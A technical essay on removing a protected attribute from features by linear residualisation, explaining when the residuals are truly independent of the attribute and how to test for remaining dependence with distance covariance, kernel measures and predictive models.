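
The residual's standard deviation is 5 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 4. Its variance is 16, compared with 25 for the original feature, so residualising keeps 64% of the variance. A stronger proxy, with a correlation of 0.9, would keep only 19%.

At age 30, length of credit history is normally distributed with a mean of 12 years and a standard deviation of 4. At age 60, the mean is 21 and the standard deviation is still 4. A lender that required more than 20 years of history would accept 2% of the 30-year-olds and 60% of the 60-year-olds. If it instead required a residual above 4, it would accept 16% of applicants at every age. Any other cut-off on the residual would also accept the same share at every age.

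The mutual information between two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²). For history and age, it is −½ ln(0.64) = 0.22 nats. This equals ln(10/8), because knowing someone's history reduces the standard deviation of their age from 10 years to 8. The mutual information between the residual and age is zero, so knowing the residual leaves the standard deviation at 10 years.

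Estimating the coefficients introduces little dependence here. With 1,000 people in the training data, the estimated slope will typically be off by about 0.013. Among new people, the residuals then have a correlation of about 0.03 with age and about 0.0005 nats of mutual information with it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how much approval rates can vary with age. Whatever the model does with the residual, the approval rate at a given age differs from the overall rate by at most √(0.0005/2), or 1.6 percentage points, on average across ages.

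Residualising can make prediction worse or better, depending on why history and age are related to the outcome. Suppose Y is a repayment score equal to history plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. The mutual information with Y is then 0.35 nats for history and only 0.19 for the residual. If Y instead equals the residual plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 4, the mutual information is 0.35 nats for the residual and only 0.19 for history, because the part of history that comes from age is unrelated to repayment and acts as noise.

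Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, draw the same distinction for credit ratings and race. If race is related to repayment only through the rating, they regard subtracting each race's average as a special modification that benefits a particular group, probably a disadvantaged one. If the rating itself is racially biased and repayment depends only on the part that is independent of race, the subtraction does not reduce accuracy. The residuals are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the regression of features on A which case applies.

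### Why normal histograms are not enough

The Gaussian proof might not apply even if the histograms of A and of each feature are all bell curves. Two variables can each be standard normal and uncorrelated without being independent. In *A Rant About Uncorrelated Normal Random Variables*, the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal (2005) reports that he asked on a PhD examination whether such variables must be independent, and no student answered correctly.

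The counterexample is short. Let A be standard normal, let W be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of A, and let the feature be X = WA. Flipping the sign of a symmetric variable at random leaves its distribution unchanged, so X is also standard normal. Its covariance with A is

Cov(X, A) = E[WA²] = E[W]·E[A²] = 0 × 1 = 0.

The regression of X on A therefore has a slope and an intercept of zero, so residualising leaves X unchanged, even though the residual R satisfies |R| = |A| for every person. If A is age measured in standard deviations from an average of 40, with a standard deviation of 10 years, a residual of 2 means that the person is either 20 or 60.

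X and A are not jointly Gaussian because their sum isn't normal. X + A equals 2A when W is +1 and 0 when W is −1, so it is 0 half the time, which is impossible for a normal variable with positive variance. The residual in this example is mean-independent of A, since it is equally likely to be a or −a when A = a. It therefore passes any check that only compares its average across values of A.

In another example from Almost Sure, the residual determines A exactly. Let X equal A when A is more than K from zero, and −A otherwise. X is standard normal for any K. The product XA is A² outside the threshold and −A² inside it. At K ≈ 1.54 their contributions to the mean cancel, so the covariance is zero and the residual is again X itself. Since |X| = |A|, anyone who sees the residual can tell whether A is inside the threshold, and can recover A by flipping the sign if it is.

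The formula −½ ln(1 − ρ²) gives zero mutual information in both examples, but the true value is infinite because the residual exactly determines the magnitude of a continuous variable. Calculating mutual information from a correlation in this way assumes that the variables are jointly Gaussian, so the result cannot be used as evidence that they are independent.

Few real features look like these contrived examples, but the examples show that the Gaussian proof depends on the joint distribution of the variables, which separate histograms cannot reveal.

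### The exact condition: a straight line plus independent noise

Joint Gaussianity is sufficient for independent residuals but not necessary. What the residuals need is that

X = a + bA + η,

where a and b are constants and η, the noise, is independent of A. The noise can have any distribution with a finite variance, and so can A.

Because η is independent of A, Cov(A, X) = b·Var(A), so the regression slope is b. The intercept is a + E[η], which leaves the residual R = η − E[η], and this is independent of A because η is.

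Conversely, if R is independent of A, then X = b₀ + b₁A + R has the required form, with R as the noise. Linear regression therefore gives residuals independent of A only when X has this form.

With several features, each has its own a and b, and the noise terms together must be independent of A. In the example with three normal variables, each feature satisfies the condition on its own, but the pair does not.

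The condition has three consequences that an analyst can look for in a scatter plot. The average of X lies on a straight line in A, and the spread and shape of the distribution of X around that line are the same at every A. Jointly Gaussian variables have all three properties. So does a feature equal to 3 + 0.3 × age plus noise that is 4 or −4 on the toss of a fair coin. The noise is far from normal, but the residual is 4 or −4 with equal probability at every age.

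Real credit history can't satisfy the condition exactly. Under the Gaussian model above, half of all 20-year-olds have more than nine years of history, which would mean they started borrowing before they were 11. Nobody has a history much longer than their adult life, so the length of history must vary less among 20-year-olds than among 60-year-olds. The Gaussian calculation is an approximation, and it is least accurate for the youngest applicants.

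In their Theorem 1, Komiyama and Shimao prove that the residuals become independent of the attribute in the limit if the features are a linear function of the attribute plus mean-zero noise independent of it. This is because the residuals approach the noise as the training data grow. They also assume a linear model of the outcome, but this part of the proof doesn't use it.

The theorem also covers "explanatory" features, which the analyst deliberately leaves unadjusted, such as working hours in a model of wages. It states that predictions become independent of the attribute if these features are independent of it. That condition is slightly too weak. The noise and the explanatory features must be jointly independent of the attribute, because the noise and an explanatory feature can each be independent of it and still determine it together, as the two coins do. This doesn't affect most of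 the paper's experiments, because their only explanatory feature is a constant.

The Gaussian proof covers the paper's simulations. Komiyama and Shimao generate each feature as 0.2 times the attribute plus noise, but they draw the noise and the attribute from a joint normal distribution with a covariance of 0.3. Theorem 1 requires noise that is independent of the attribute, and this noise isn't. The residuals still become independent of the attribute, because its variance is 1, so the regression slope approaches 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and joint normality makes what remains independent of it. The theorem's assumption therefore holds with a slope of 0.5 and a different noise term. The simulations measured only the correlation between predictions and the attribute, which stayed close to zero with 1,000 or more people. The Gaussian proof implies the stronger result that the predictions were close to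 independent of the attribute.

When the condition holds, a residual also indicates a person's rank among people with the same value of A. Lum and Johndrow adjust a feature X by replacing it with its percentile among people with the same value of A. If X is a straight line in A plus normal noise with standard deviation σ, that percentile is Φ(R/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so ordering people by residual is the same as ordering them by percentile. In the credit history example, a residual of +4 puts someone at the 84th percentile for their age, whether they are 30 or 60. Lum and Johndrow's method does not require normal noise. When they adjusted the logarithm of age for race in data on criminal defendants, they estimated the shape of the noise from the observed residuals and assumed only a linear average and independent errors.

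Independence also holds only for the column used in the regression. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* residualises on an estimate of the protected attribute and claims only that weighted sums of the residuals are less correlated with that estimate than weighted sums of the features are. This caution is justified even in the Gaussian case. In the credit history example, suppose the lender doesn't know applicants' ages and uses estimates with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 5 years. The slope then falls from 0.3 to 0.24, and the residuals are independent of estimated age but still have a correlation of 0.14 with true age.

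### Attributes with two groups

A two-group attribute cannot be jointly Gaussian with any feature. Joint Gaussianity requires each variable to be normal on its own, and an attribute A that takes only the values 0 and 1 is not normal. Theorem C.1 therefore never applies when the attribute is sex, or race coded in indicator columns, even if the features are normal.

The condition of a straight line plus independent noise does still apply, and it becomes simpler. Two group averages always lie on a straight line, so that part of the condition holds automatically. What remains is that the two groups' distributions differ only by a shift. If d is the gap between the group averages, this means that

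P(X ≤ x + d | A = 1) = P(X ≤ x | A = 0) for every x.

Subtracting each group's average then lays one distribution exactly on top of the other, and the residual is independent of A.

Baer and colleagues use the simplest case, in which credit ratings are normally distributed within each race, with different averages but a variance of 1 in each. A rating minus the average for the person's race then has a standard normal distribution in every group. A normal distribution is determined by its average and variance, so two with the same variance can differ only by a shift.

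A histogram of the feature across the whole population doesn't show whether the residuals are independent of the group. If the two group averages are four standard deviations apart, the combined histogram has two humps, but the residuals can still be independent of the group. The combined histogram can also look like a single bell curve when one group is much more spread out than the other, in which case the residuals do depend on the group.

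Whether the residuals are independent of the attribute can depend on the scale of the feature. Suppose incomes in one group are 10% higher than in the other at every point of the distribution. Their spread is also 10% larger, so the residuals of income depend on the group. But the logarithms of income differ only by a constant, ln(1.1) ≈ 0.095, so the residuals of log income are independent of the group. Taking logarithms before the regression is therefore worthwhile for features such as income, where group differences are often closer to proportional than to fixed.

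With several features, the shift has to apply to their joint distribution. If the features are jointly Gaussian within each group, the groups need the same covariance matrix, so the correlations between features have to match as well as the variances. Suppose two residuals are each standard normal in both groups, but have a correlation of 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. Each residual on its own is independent of A. But their sum has a variance of 3 in the first group and 1 in the second, so a rule that accepts everyone with a sum above 2 would accept 12% of the first group and 2% of the second.

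An attribute with more than two categories needs every category's distribution to be a shifted copy of the others, and the shifts can be of any size as long as each category has its own column. If the analyst removes sex and age together, the requirement is

X = a + b₁ × sex + b₂ × age + η,

with η independent of the pair. This rules out a feature that rises faster with age for men than for women, unless the regression includes a further column for the product of sex and age.

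Yes-or-no features, such as whether someone owns a home, almost never meet the condition that the two groups' distributions are shifted copies of each other. Such a feature can only be 0 or 1, so if a group contains both values, any nonzero shift produces a value the feature cannot take. The condition holds only if the share of homeowners is the same in both groups, in which case there was nothing to remove, or if the feature is constant within each group, in which case every residual is zero.

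## How residuals can still reveal the attribute, and how to test them

Residuals are independent of A only if every feature is a linear function of A plus noise that is independent of A. Few real features meet this condition exactly. When a feature doesn't, its residuals still have zero covariance with A, so correlation, the most obvious test, doesn't detect the dependence. A model may still be able to work out A from the residuals' spread, from a nonlinear trend that the linear fit left in them, or from several features' residuals together.

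### Unequal spread

Take two groups of equal size whose residuals are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 5 in the narrow group and 15 in the wide group. Both groups have the same average, so the residuals are uncorrelated with A and mean-independent of it. Yet a rule that selects everyone with a residual above 10 selects 2.3% of the narrow group and 25% of the wide group. Of the people with the top 10% of residuals, about 98% belong to the wide group. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicted incomes that have the same average for men and women but a larger variance for one gender. The top 10% of earners might then all have the same gender.

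The cut-off determines which group has a larger share of its members selected. A cut-off of −10 selects 98% of the narrow group and only 75% of the wide one, while a cut-off of zero selects half of each.

The size of a residual can also be used to guess the group. The two normal curves cross about 7.9 from zero, so the best guess is "wide" for residuals beyond that distance and "narrow" for the rest. This rule is right for 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide group, or 74% overall.

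Komiyama and Shimao found differences of this kind in real data. In their data on American communities, the unemployment rate varies much more among places with a large Black population than among places with a small one. In the Adult census data, the age distributions of men and women differ in shape as well as spread, because most of the women fall into the youngest category. They therefore rescaled the residuals to have the same variance in both groups. They also dropped any feature that was constant within one group, since it would nearly identify the group. Rescaling solves the problem in the normal example above, but it can't remove a difference in shape like the one in the Adult ages.

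### Features with few possible values

Residualising can turn a weak proxy into a perfect one. Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of another own their homes. If the groups are equally large, the best guess of someone's group from home ownership is right only 60% of the time. After the regression subtracts each group's average, owners have a residual of 0.3 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, while non-owners have −0.7 and −0.5. Each of the four values occurs in only one group, so the residual identifies the group every time. Rescaling the residuals to have the same variance in both groups doesn't help, because the four values still differ.

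The worked example in Fairlearn's documentation removes the correlation between Medicare coverage and an indicator for African American patients. Coverage is a yes-or-no feature, so the adjusted column has two values for African American patients and two different values for everyone else. The adjusted column's correlation with the indicator rounds to zero, but anyone who looks at the column can tell which patients are African American.

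Features recorded in whole numbers have the same weakness. If the group averages are 12.3 and 14.8, every residual in the first group is 0.7 above a whole number and every residual in the second is 0.2 above one. If the attribute is numerical, such as age, the digits after the decimal point can help narrow it down, because the regression subtracts a slightly different amount at each age.

Weon and Kang (2026) measured a similar effect in AI evaluation scores in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*. They took the scores that a language classifier gave to 2,400 sentence pairs and subtracted the part that a regression could predict from surface features of the text. They then tried to predict, from the score alone, whether a separate model based only on surface features had flagged the pair. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flagged pair ranks above a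 randomly chosen unflagged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The adjustment lowered the AUC from 0.627 to 0.451 for a linear model but raised it from 0.581 to 0.827 for a random forest, a non-linear model that averages many decision trees.

The likely reason is that the classifier's original scores were almost yes-or-no, with 54% below 0.05 and 40% above 0.95. A pair with a predicted score of 0.7 therefore usually had a residual near −0.7 or 0.3. Among pairs with residuals below −0.5, 93% had been flagged. The share was 26% between −0.5 and 0.15, 88% between 0.15 and 0.5, and 35% above 0.5. Because the share falls, rises and falls again, a few cut-offs can capture the pattern but a straight line can't.

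Comparing averages and spreads would not have exposed the problem, because the adjustment reduced the gap between the averages of flagged and unflagged pairs from 0.250 to −0.007 and left the ratio of their standard deviations near 1.1. On two question-answering datasets, where the scores did not bunch at the extremes, the random forest did little better than guessing after the adjustment. Weon and Kang could not confirm the explanation directly, because too few of the sentence pairs had intermediate scores.

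### Curved relations

If a feature follows a curve in A, subtracting a straight line leaves the curve behind. Let A be age in decades from 45, so that a 25-year-old has A = −2 and a 65-year-old has A = 2, and suppose that ages are spread symmetrically around 45. Let the feature be X = A². Its covariance with age is

Cov(X, A) = E[A³] − E[A²]·E[A] = 0,

because both E[A³] and E[A] are zero by symmetry. The regression line is therefore flat, and the residual is A² minus its average. If that average is 2, a residual of 2 means that A² = 4, so the person is either 25 or 65. A rule that accepts only residuals below zero accepts everyone between about 31 and 59 and nobody else.

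Many real features rise and then fall with age, or fall and then rise, though rarely this neatly. Car accident rates, for example, are higher among young and very old drivers than among those in between.

Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2025), in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*, show how non-linear relations can limit linear methods. They predicted incomes in Montana from census data, with age as the protected attribute. Their linear method, which is related to residualising, repeatedly finds a combination of features that predicts age and removes it. They then trained a non-linear model on what was left. Its predictions at first became less dependent on age, but after a certain point further rounds, up to a total of 200, made them less accurate without making them fairer. A version that also removed non-linear relations kept improving fairness,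 though it lost accuracy too.

### Residuals that reveal the attribute only in combination

Each residual can be independent of A even when several together reveal it. In the earlier two-coin example, A, R₁ and R₂ are each +1 or −1, and R₂ = A × R₁. Neither R₁ nor R₂ alone helps predict A, but their product equals A.

A milder version could easily occur in real data, because two features may be more closely related in one group than in another. In the earlier example, two standard normal residuals have a correlation of 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. The best rule is to guess the first group when the two residuals have the same sign and the second group otherwise, which is right two-thirds of the time. With ten such pairs, independent of one another within each group, we can multiply the two residuals in each pair and add up the products. The sign of the total gives the right group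 95% of the time. All twenty residuals would pass any test applied to them one at a time.

### What a correlation test can show

The correlation between the residuals and the attribute is zero by construction in the training data, so computing it there can only reveal a coding error, such as a missing intercept, and provides no evidence that the two are independent.

On new people, the correlation measures the sampling error in the regression coefficients. The error in each feature is usually small, but with many features the errors can add up. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a paper on removing attributes from the internal representations of large pretrained models, gives a rough formula for how much. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* considers d features that are normally distributed within each group, in a training set of n people of whom a share p belong to one group. After linear removal,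 the best possible linear score would separate the groups among new people with an AUC of about

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n·p(1 − p)))).

Residualising leaves an error in all d features rather than d − 1, which makes almost no difference when d is large. With 100 features and 1,000 people in two equal groups, the formula gives 0.67. If one group makes up only 5% of the training data, it gives 0.85. These values are upper limits, because anyone exploiting the errors must first estimate which combination of features reveals them. A small leftover gap in each feature, or in a weighted sum chosen in advance, therefore does not rule out a larger gap in some other combination.

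New people also need to be separate from the training data. One of Weon and Kang's datasets had several candidate answers to each question. When answers to the same question could fall on both sides of the split, the leftover correlation was 0.047, just under their limit of 0.05, but it was 0.139 when they kept each question's answers together. An analyst should likewise keep repeat visits by one patient, or members of one household, on the same side.

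### Comparing distributions between groups

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of a residual in two groups. For every value r, it computes the share of each group with a residual at or below r. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares, which is also the largest gap in selection rates that any single cut-off on the residual could produce. For the normal residuals with standard deviations of 5 and 15, the statistic is 0.24. This gap occurs at a cut-off of 7.9, with 6% of the narrow group and 30% of the wide group above it.

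Whether a gap counts as evidence depends on the size of the groups. With 500 people in each, a gap above about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level. With 950 in one group and 50 in the other, the gap has to exceed about 0.20, so a difference of 15 percentage points in selection rates could easily go unnoticed. Testing many features also produces false positives. Among 100 mutually independent residuals that are all independent of A, about five will fail at the 5% level by chance, so the analyst needs a stricter threshold.

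The test examines one residual at a time, so it misses joint dependence entirely. It is also poor at detecting the pattern in whole-number features. For example, the residuals might end in 0.7 in one group and 0.2 in the other, which identifies the group with certainty. But if the feature has a standard deviation of 10 within each group, the share of residuals below any cut-off differs between the groups by at most about 2 percentage points.

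A numerical attribute has to be cut into bands first, and the choice of bands can change the result. In the example with X = A², the residuals of people under 45 have exactly the same distribution as those of people over 45. If the analyst instead splits people into three equal age bands, the residuals of the middle band don't overlap with those of the other two.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance tests all the residuals at once and doesn't require bands. Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced it in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008). The idea is to check whether people who are far apart on the residuals also tend to be far apart on A, or unusually close. The calculation has three steps:

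1. For every pair of people, compute the distance between their residuals, treating each person's residuals as a point in space, and the distance between their values of A.
2. Centre both sets of distances. From the distance between two people, subtract each person's average distance to everyone, and add back the overall average.
3. Multiply the two centred distances for each pair and average the products over all pairs.

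The result is the squared distance covariance. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) states that, in the population, it is zero if and only if the residuals and A are independent, provided that both have finite averages. *A Basic Treatment of the Distance Covariance* (2022) shows why by deriving the same quantity as a weighted total of the squared differences between the joint characteristic function of the two variables and the product of their separate ones. This total is zero only if the two functions are equal everywhere, which, as in the proof for Gaussian variables, happens only if the variables are independent.

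The two coins give a simple illustration. There are four equally common kinds of people, one for each combination of R₁ and R₂. Two people who differ on one residual are a distance of 2 apart, and they always have different values of A, also 2 apart. Two people who differ on both residuals are 2.83 apart but have the same A. Everyone has the same average distance to the rest, 1.71 on the residuals and 1 on A, so the calculation reduces to the average product of the distances minus the product of their averages:

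2 − 1.71 × 1 = 0.29.

With R₁ alone, the same calculation gives 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. Dividing by a measure of the spread of each variable and taking the square root gives the distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.53 here.

In a finite sample, the distance covariance is almost always above zero, even if the variables are independent. Analysts therefore usually run a permutation test, shuffling the values of A among people many times and checking how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one. With two groups, this amounts to comparing the whole joint distributions of their residuals. *Universally Consistent K-Sample Tests via Dependence Measures* (2019) proves that distance covariance then gives the same permutation p-value as the energy statistic, an established test of whether two samples come from the same distribution.

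The test should use people who were not in the regression's training data. In the training data, the residuals have exactly zero correlation with the attribute, while the shuffled data have small correlations by chance, so the residuals look more independent of the attribute than they are.

The main weakness of distance covariance is that irrelevant features dilute it. Adding 98 more fair coins, unrelated to A, to the two in the example lowers the distance correlation from 0.53 to about 0.02, although the first two coins still determine A exactly. A feature whose values vary widely, such as income in dollars, can also dominate the distances, so the analyst should put all residuals on a common scale first.

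*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (Lee, Antonio and colleagues, 2025) uses distance covariance to measure the dependence of a model's predictions on several protected attributes. One of its methods joins the attributes into a single vector to detect differences between combinations of sex and ethnicity, and this method also works for testing residuals. The computing time grows with the square of the number of people, compared with the cube for a kernel-based method that handles the same range of attributes. Even so, 100,000 people form about 5 billion pairs, so testing a large dataset may require using a random subset.

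### Kernel measures

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, or HSIC, is closely related. It replaces distances with similarities, which a function called a kernel computes for each pair of people. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

exp(−γ‖r − r′‖²),

which is 1 for two people with identical residuals and approaches 0 as they move apart. HSIC centres the similarities on the residuals and on A, and averages their products over all pairs. Li and colleagues note that, for a broad family of kernels that includes the Gaussian, the population value is zero exactly when the variables are independent.

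Distance covariance is equivalent to HSIC with a kernel built from distances, which makes it a special case of HSIC. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) connects the two families, and *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (2024) summarises the result.

An analyst can choose different kernels to look for dependence at different scales, but a bad choice can hide it. Li and colleagues warn that the value of HSIC depends strongly on the kernel, its settings and the units of measurement. The choice matters particularly for residuals, because if γ is very small for both the residuals and A, HSIC becomes approximately proportional to the squared covariance, which residualising has already set to zero. If γ is very large, the kernel treats each person as similar only to themselves, and the test has little power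 to detect anything. Trying several values of γ is sensible, as long as the permutation test repeats the whole search for each shuffle.

### Predicting the attribute from the residuals

The most direct test is to train a model to predict A from all the residuals and measure how well it does on people outside its training data. If it predicts A better than guessing, by more than chance would explain, the residuals are not independent of A. The result is easy to interpret because a downstream model has access to the same information.

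The model used to predict the attribute from the residuals has to be flexible. With two groups, a logistic regression fitted to the training residuals gives every residual a weight of exactly zero, because the groups' averages are equal. A random forest, boosted trees or a neural network can detect differences between the groups in the spread of the residuals and in how they combine.

The test should use three separate sets of people, one to fit the residualising regression, one to train the model that predicts A, and one to measure that model's accuracy. Reusing the first set can make the residuals look safer than they are. Suppose the two groups' average residuals are exactly equal and the analyst holds out one person with an unusually high residual. The rest of that person's group then averages slightly less than the other group, so a model trained on everyone else learns to associate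 high residuals with the other group and tends to misclassify the held-out person. Over many held-out people, this can push the measured accuracy below chance and cancel out a real signal.

Accuracy is a poor measure if one group is much larger than the other. In the earlier example, the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 in the narrow group and 15 in the wide group. If the narrow group makes up 5% of people, the wide group is the better guess even for a residual of exactly zero. The best possible model therefore always guesses "wide" and is right 95% of the time, which is no better than guessing without the residuals. AUC is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the group sizes. Ranking people by the absolute value of their residuals gives an AUC of 0.80.

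*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* discusses this problem and encounters it in its experiments. The researchers trained models on residualised features, then tried to infer the protected attribute from the models' predictions. On a German credit dataset where 80% of people belong to one group, the inference was 80% accurate for every model. On the Adult dataset, where the larger group makes up 67%, it was 73% and 72% accurate for two non-linear models and 67% accurate for the other three. The Adult results suggest that some of the predictions were not independent of the attribute, but the German results don't show that the predictions there were independent of it.

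Failing to predict the attribute from the residuals does not prove that they are independent of it. The test set may be too small. With 1,000 people in two equal groups, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 52% is hard to tell from guessing. The model may also be unable to find the pattern. A decision tree chooses one split at a time, and in the coin example no single split helps. A forest will usually find the pattern when there are only two residuals, but with 98 irrelevant ones added it rarely splits on both of the right residuals in succession. Patterns in the digits of whole-number features are also hard for a tree to find, because it needs separate splits around each whole number.

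When A is numerical, analysts often judge predictions by R², the share of the variance of A that they explain, but R² can be zero even when the residuals reveal a lot about A. In the example with X = A², a residual of 2 means that a person is 25 or 65 with equal probability, so the best prediction of their age by this measure is 45. The best prediction is also 45 for every other residual, so even a perfect model has an R² of zero, although the residual narrows the age down to two values. An analyst can guard against this by also predicting A², or by predicting which of several age bands a person belongs to. Full independence means that no function of the residuals predicts any function of A better than a constant does, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

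With unlimited data, the tests would give the following results on the three simplest examples:

| Test | Spreads of 5 and 15, equal groups | Residual of X = A² | Two coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one residual at a time | 0.24 | 0 with two equal age bands, 1 between the middle and outer of three | 0 |
| Distance correlation, all residuals | Above 0 | Above 0 | 0.53 |
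| Best prediction of A | 74% accuracy | R² of 0 | 100% accuracy |

### An experiment with breast-cancer genes

Janssen and colleagues applied the prediction test to measurements of 50 genes in 571 breast-cancer patients. Ten of the genes have known links to the disease, and the other 40 were chosen at random. They treated each gene in turn as the protected attribute and trained a random forest to predict it from the other 49. They did this first with the original values, and then after removing the other genes' dependence on it by linear regression or by pairwise optimal transport, a method that matches whole distributions instead of averages.

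They measured success by the out-of-bag R² of a random forest, which trains each tree on a random sample of the patients and predicts each patient's value using only the trees that were not trained on that patient. With the original values, R² was above 0.2 for most genes and above 0.4 for many. Much of this predictability remained after linear regression, whereas R² was 0 for all 50 genes after pairwise optimal transport. In a separate comparison, regression usually left the genes almost unchanged, which fits with how little dependence it removed.

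Janssen and colleagues attribute the failure of regression to strongly non-linear relations between the genes. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this, because some of the remaining dependence may be linear. They adjusted a gene only if its slope had a p-value below 0.01, so with 571 patients, a gene could have a correlation of up to about 0.11 with the target and remain unadjusted. If all 49 genes had a correlation of 0.1 with the target and none with one another, a linear model could explain 49% of the target's variance. Real genes are correlated with one another, so the actual share is probably much smaller.

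The R² of zero for optimal transport also needs caution. The researchers assume that a random forest is the best possible predictor, and R² can be zero despite a relation like the one between A and A². They also don't describe using separate patients to fit the adjustment. The out-of-bag method holds patients out of the trees but not out of the adjustment, so the score may be too low. The experiment is good evidence that linear regression, as they applied it, left a lot of dependence, but weaker evidence that optimal transport left none.

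A second dataset describes 643 river catchments in the United States by 29 characteristics, such as climate, soil and geology. These are so closely related that the model could predict each from the others with an R² of at least 0.65. Neither linear regression nor pairwise optimal transport removed all the dependence, so passing the test on one dataset is little reason to skip it on another.

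## From residuals to predictions: what linear and non-linear models do with them

Residuals that are uncorrelated with the protected attribute can still contain information about it. A linear regression on these residuals gives two groups the same average prediction, but a decision tree or a neural network can use the remaining information in ways that make the averages differ. In some experiments, residualising made the predictions of such non-linear models less equal than leaving the features alone.

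### What a linear regression does with residuals

Take the four people from the earlier example, with feature values of 40 and 60 in group 0 and 50 and 70 in group 1. Suppose that the outcome is

Y = 5 + 0.2X + A.

Y is then 13 and 17 in group 0 and 16 and 20 in group 1, so the group averages are 15 and 18. The table compares three regressions. The last column gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

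| Inputs | Fitted model | Average prediction, group 0 | Average prediction, group 1 | Gap | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and A | 5 + 0.2X + A | 15 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| X only | 4.4 + 0.22X | 15.4 | 17.6 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| R only | 16.5 + 0.2R | 16.5 | 16.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Dropping A from the regression closes only about a quarter of the gap, because X is a proxy for A. The coefficient on X rises from 0.2 to 0.22, and the extra 0.02 comes from X's correlation with group membership. Replacing X with its residuals returns the coefficient to 0.2, the same as when the regression included A.

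This is an instance of the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which takes its name from three economists. A least-squares regression of Y on the residuals gives the same coefficients as a regression of Y on the original features and A together. *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* proves this for any number of features and protected attributes. To see why it holds for one of each, write the full regression as c₀ + c₁X + c₂A and substitute X = b₀ + b₁A + R:

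c₀ + c₁X + c₂A = (c₀ + c₁b₀) + c₁R + (c₂ + c₁b₁)A.

Both sides give the same predictions, so the right-hand side is the least-squares fit on R and A, and the coefficient of R is still c₁. Since R has zero covariance with A, removing A from this regression doesn't change the coefficient of R.

Dropping A does remove the last term. In the example, its coefficient is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, which is the whole gap. One point of the gap is the direct effect of A, and the other two come from group 1's higher values of X.

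Closing the gap has a predictable cost. If p is the share of people in group 1, the mean squared error in the training data rises by

gap² × p(1 − p)

compared with the regression that includes A. Here that is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and its square root is the RMSE of 1.5.

The coefficients of this regression match those of the full regression only if the analyst uses ordinary least squares and removes all of the features' correlation with A. If the analyst removes only half of it, the coefficient in the example is 0.224 and the gap is 1.1. After full removal, the predictions are uncorrelated with A whatever the weights are, so they remain uncorrelated under methods that shrink the weights, such as ridge regression or the lasso.

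Every column in the final model has to be uncorrelated with A. An analyst who wants squares or products of features should therefore compute them from the original features and then residualise them too. In the earlier example with two coins, the product of the coins equals A. Residualising the product turns it into a column of zeros, whereas multiplying the two residuals inside the model would recover A.

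### What the linear guarantee is worth

With two groups, predictions that are uncorrelated with A have the same average in both. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, call this condition mean demographic parity. They argue that it can be the right target when the concern is a systematic difference in averages, such as average recommended salaries. Full independence would also require the spread and extremes of the predictions to match across groups, which can make the predictions less accurate.

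For an attribute such as age, a linear regression on residuals may not achieve even mean demographic parity. Petrulionyte and colleagues measure violations by averaging the predictions at each value of A and taking the variance of those averages. In the earlier credit history example, the average residual was −1 at age 30, +2 at age 50 and −1 at age 70. If a model's predictions are a constant plus the residual, this measure is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, although the predictions are uncorrelated with age.

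### Logistic regression

Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It computes a weighted sum of the residuals plus a constant, called the log-odds, and converts this to a probability:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The log-odds are a weighted sum of the residuals, so they are uncorrelated with A. The probabilities may still be correlated with A, because converting log-odds to probabilities is non-linear.

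Suppose the log-odds are −2.5 or −1.5 in one group and −4 or 0 in the other, with each value equally common. The mean log-odds are −2 in both groups, but the probabilities are 8% and 18% in the first group and 2% and 50% in the second, so the average probability is 13% in the first and 26% in the second. Such gaps are small if nearly all the probabilities lie between about 30% and 70%, where the logistic curve is almost straight.

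The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem doesn't hold for logistic regression either. Suppose A splits people into two equally large groups, and R is 1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. Suppose also that the log-odds of a positive outcome are R + 2 in one group and R − 2 in the other. A logistic regression on R and A gives R a coefficient of 1. Without A, the outcome is positive for 61% of people with R = 1 and 39% of people with R = −1, so the coefficient falls to 0.45, even though R and A are independent.

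*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* attributes the change to logistic regression's assumption of a fixed amount of noise. When A no longer explains part of the variation in the outcome, the other coefficients have to shrink. The predictions in this example are still independent of A, but the coefficient no longer describes how R affects the log-odds among people with the same value of A. *Linear Orthogonalization* reports similar coefficients with and without A in its experiments, so the change may often be small in practice.

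### Cut-offs

Lenders and employers usually turn a score into a decision by applying a cut-off. Zero correlation with the protected attribute then doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, even if the score comes from a linear regression. Komiyama and Shimao warn that, with their own algorithm, a linear classifier can accept different shares of the two groups if the features are more spread out in one of them, as in the earlier example with standard deviations of 5 and 15.

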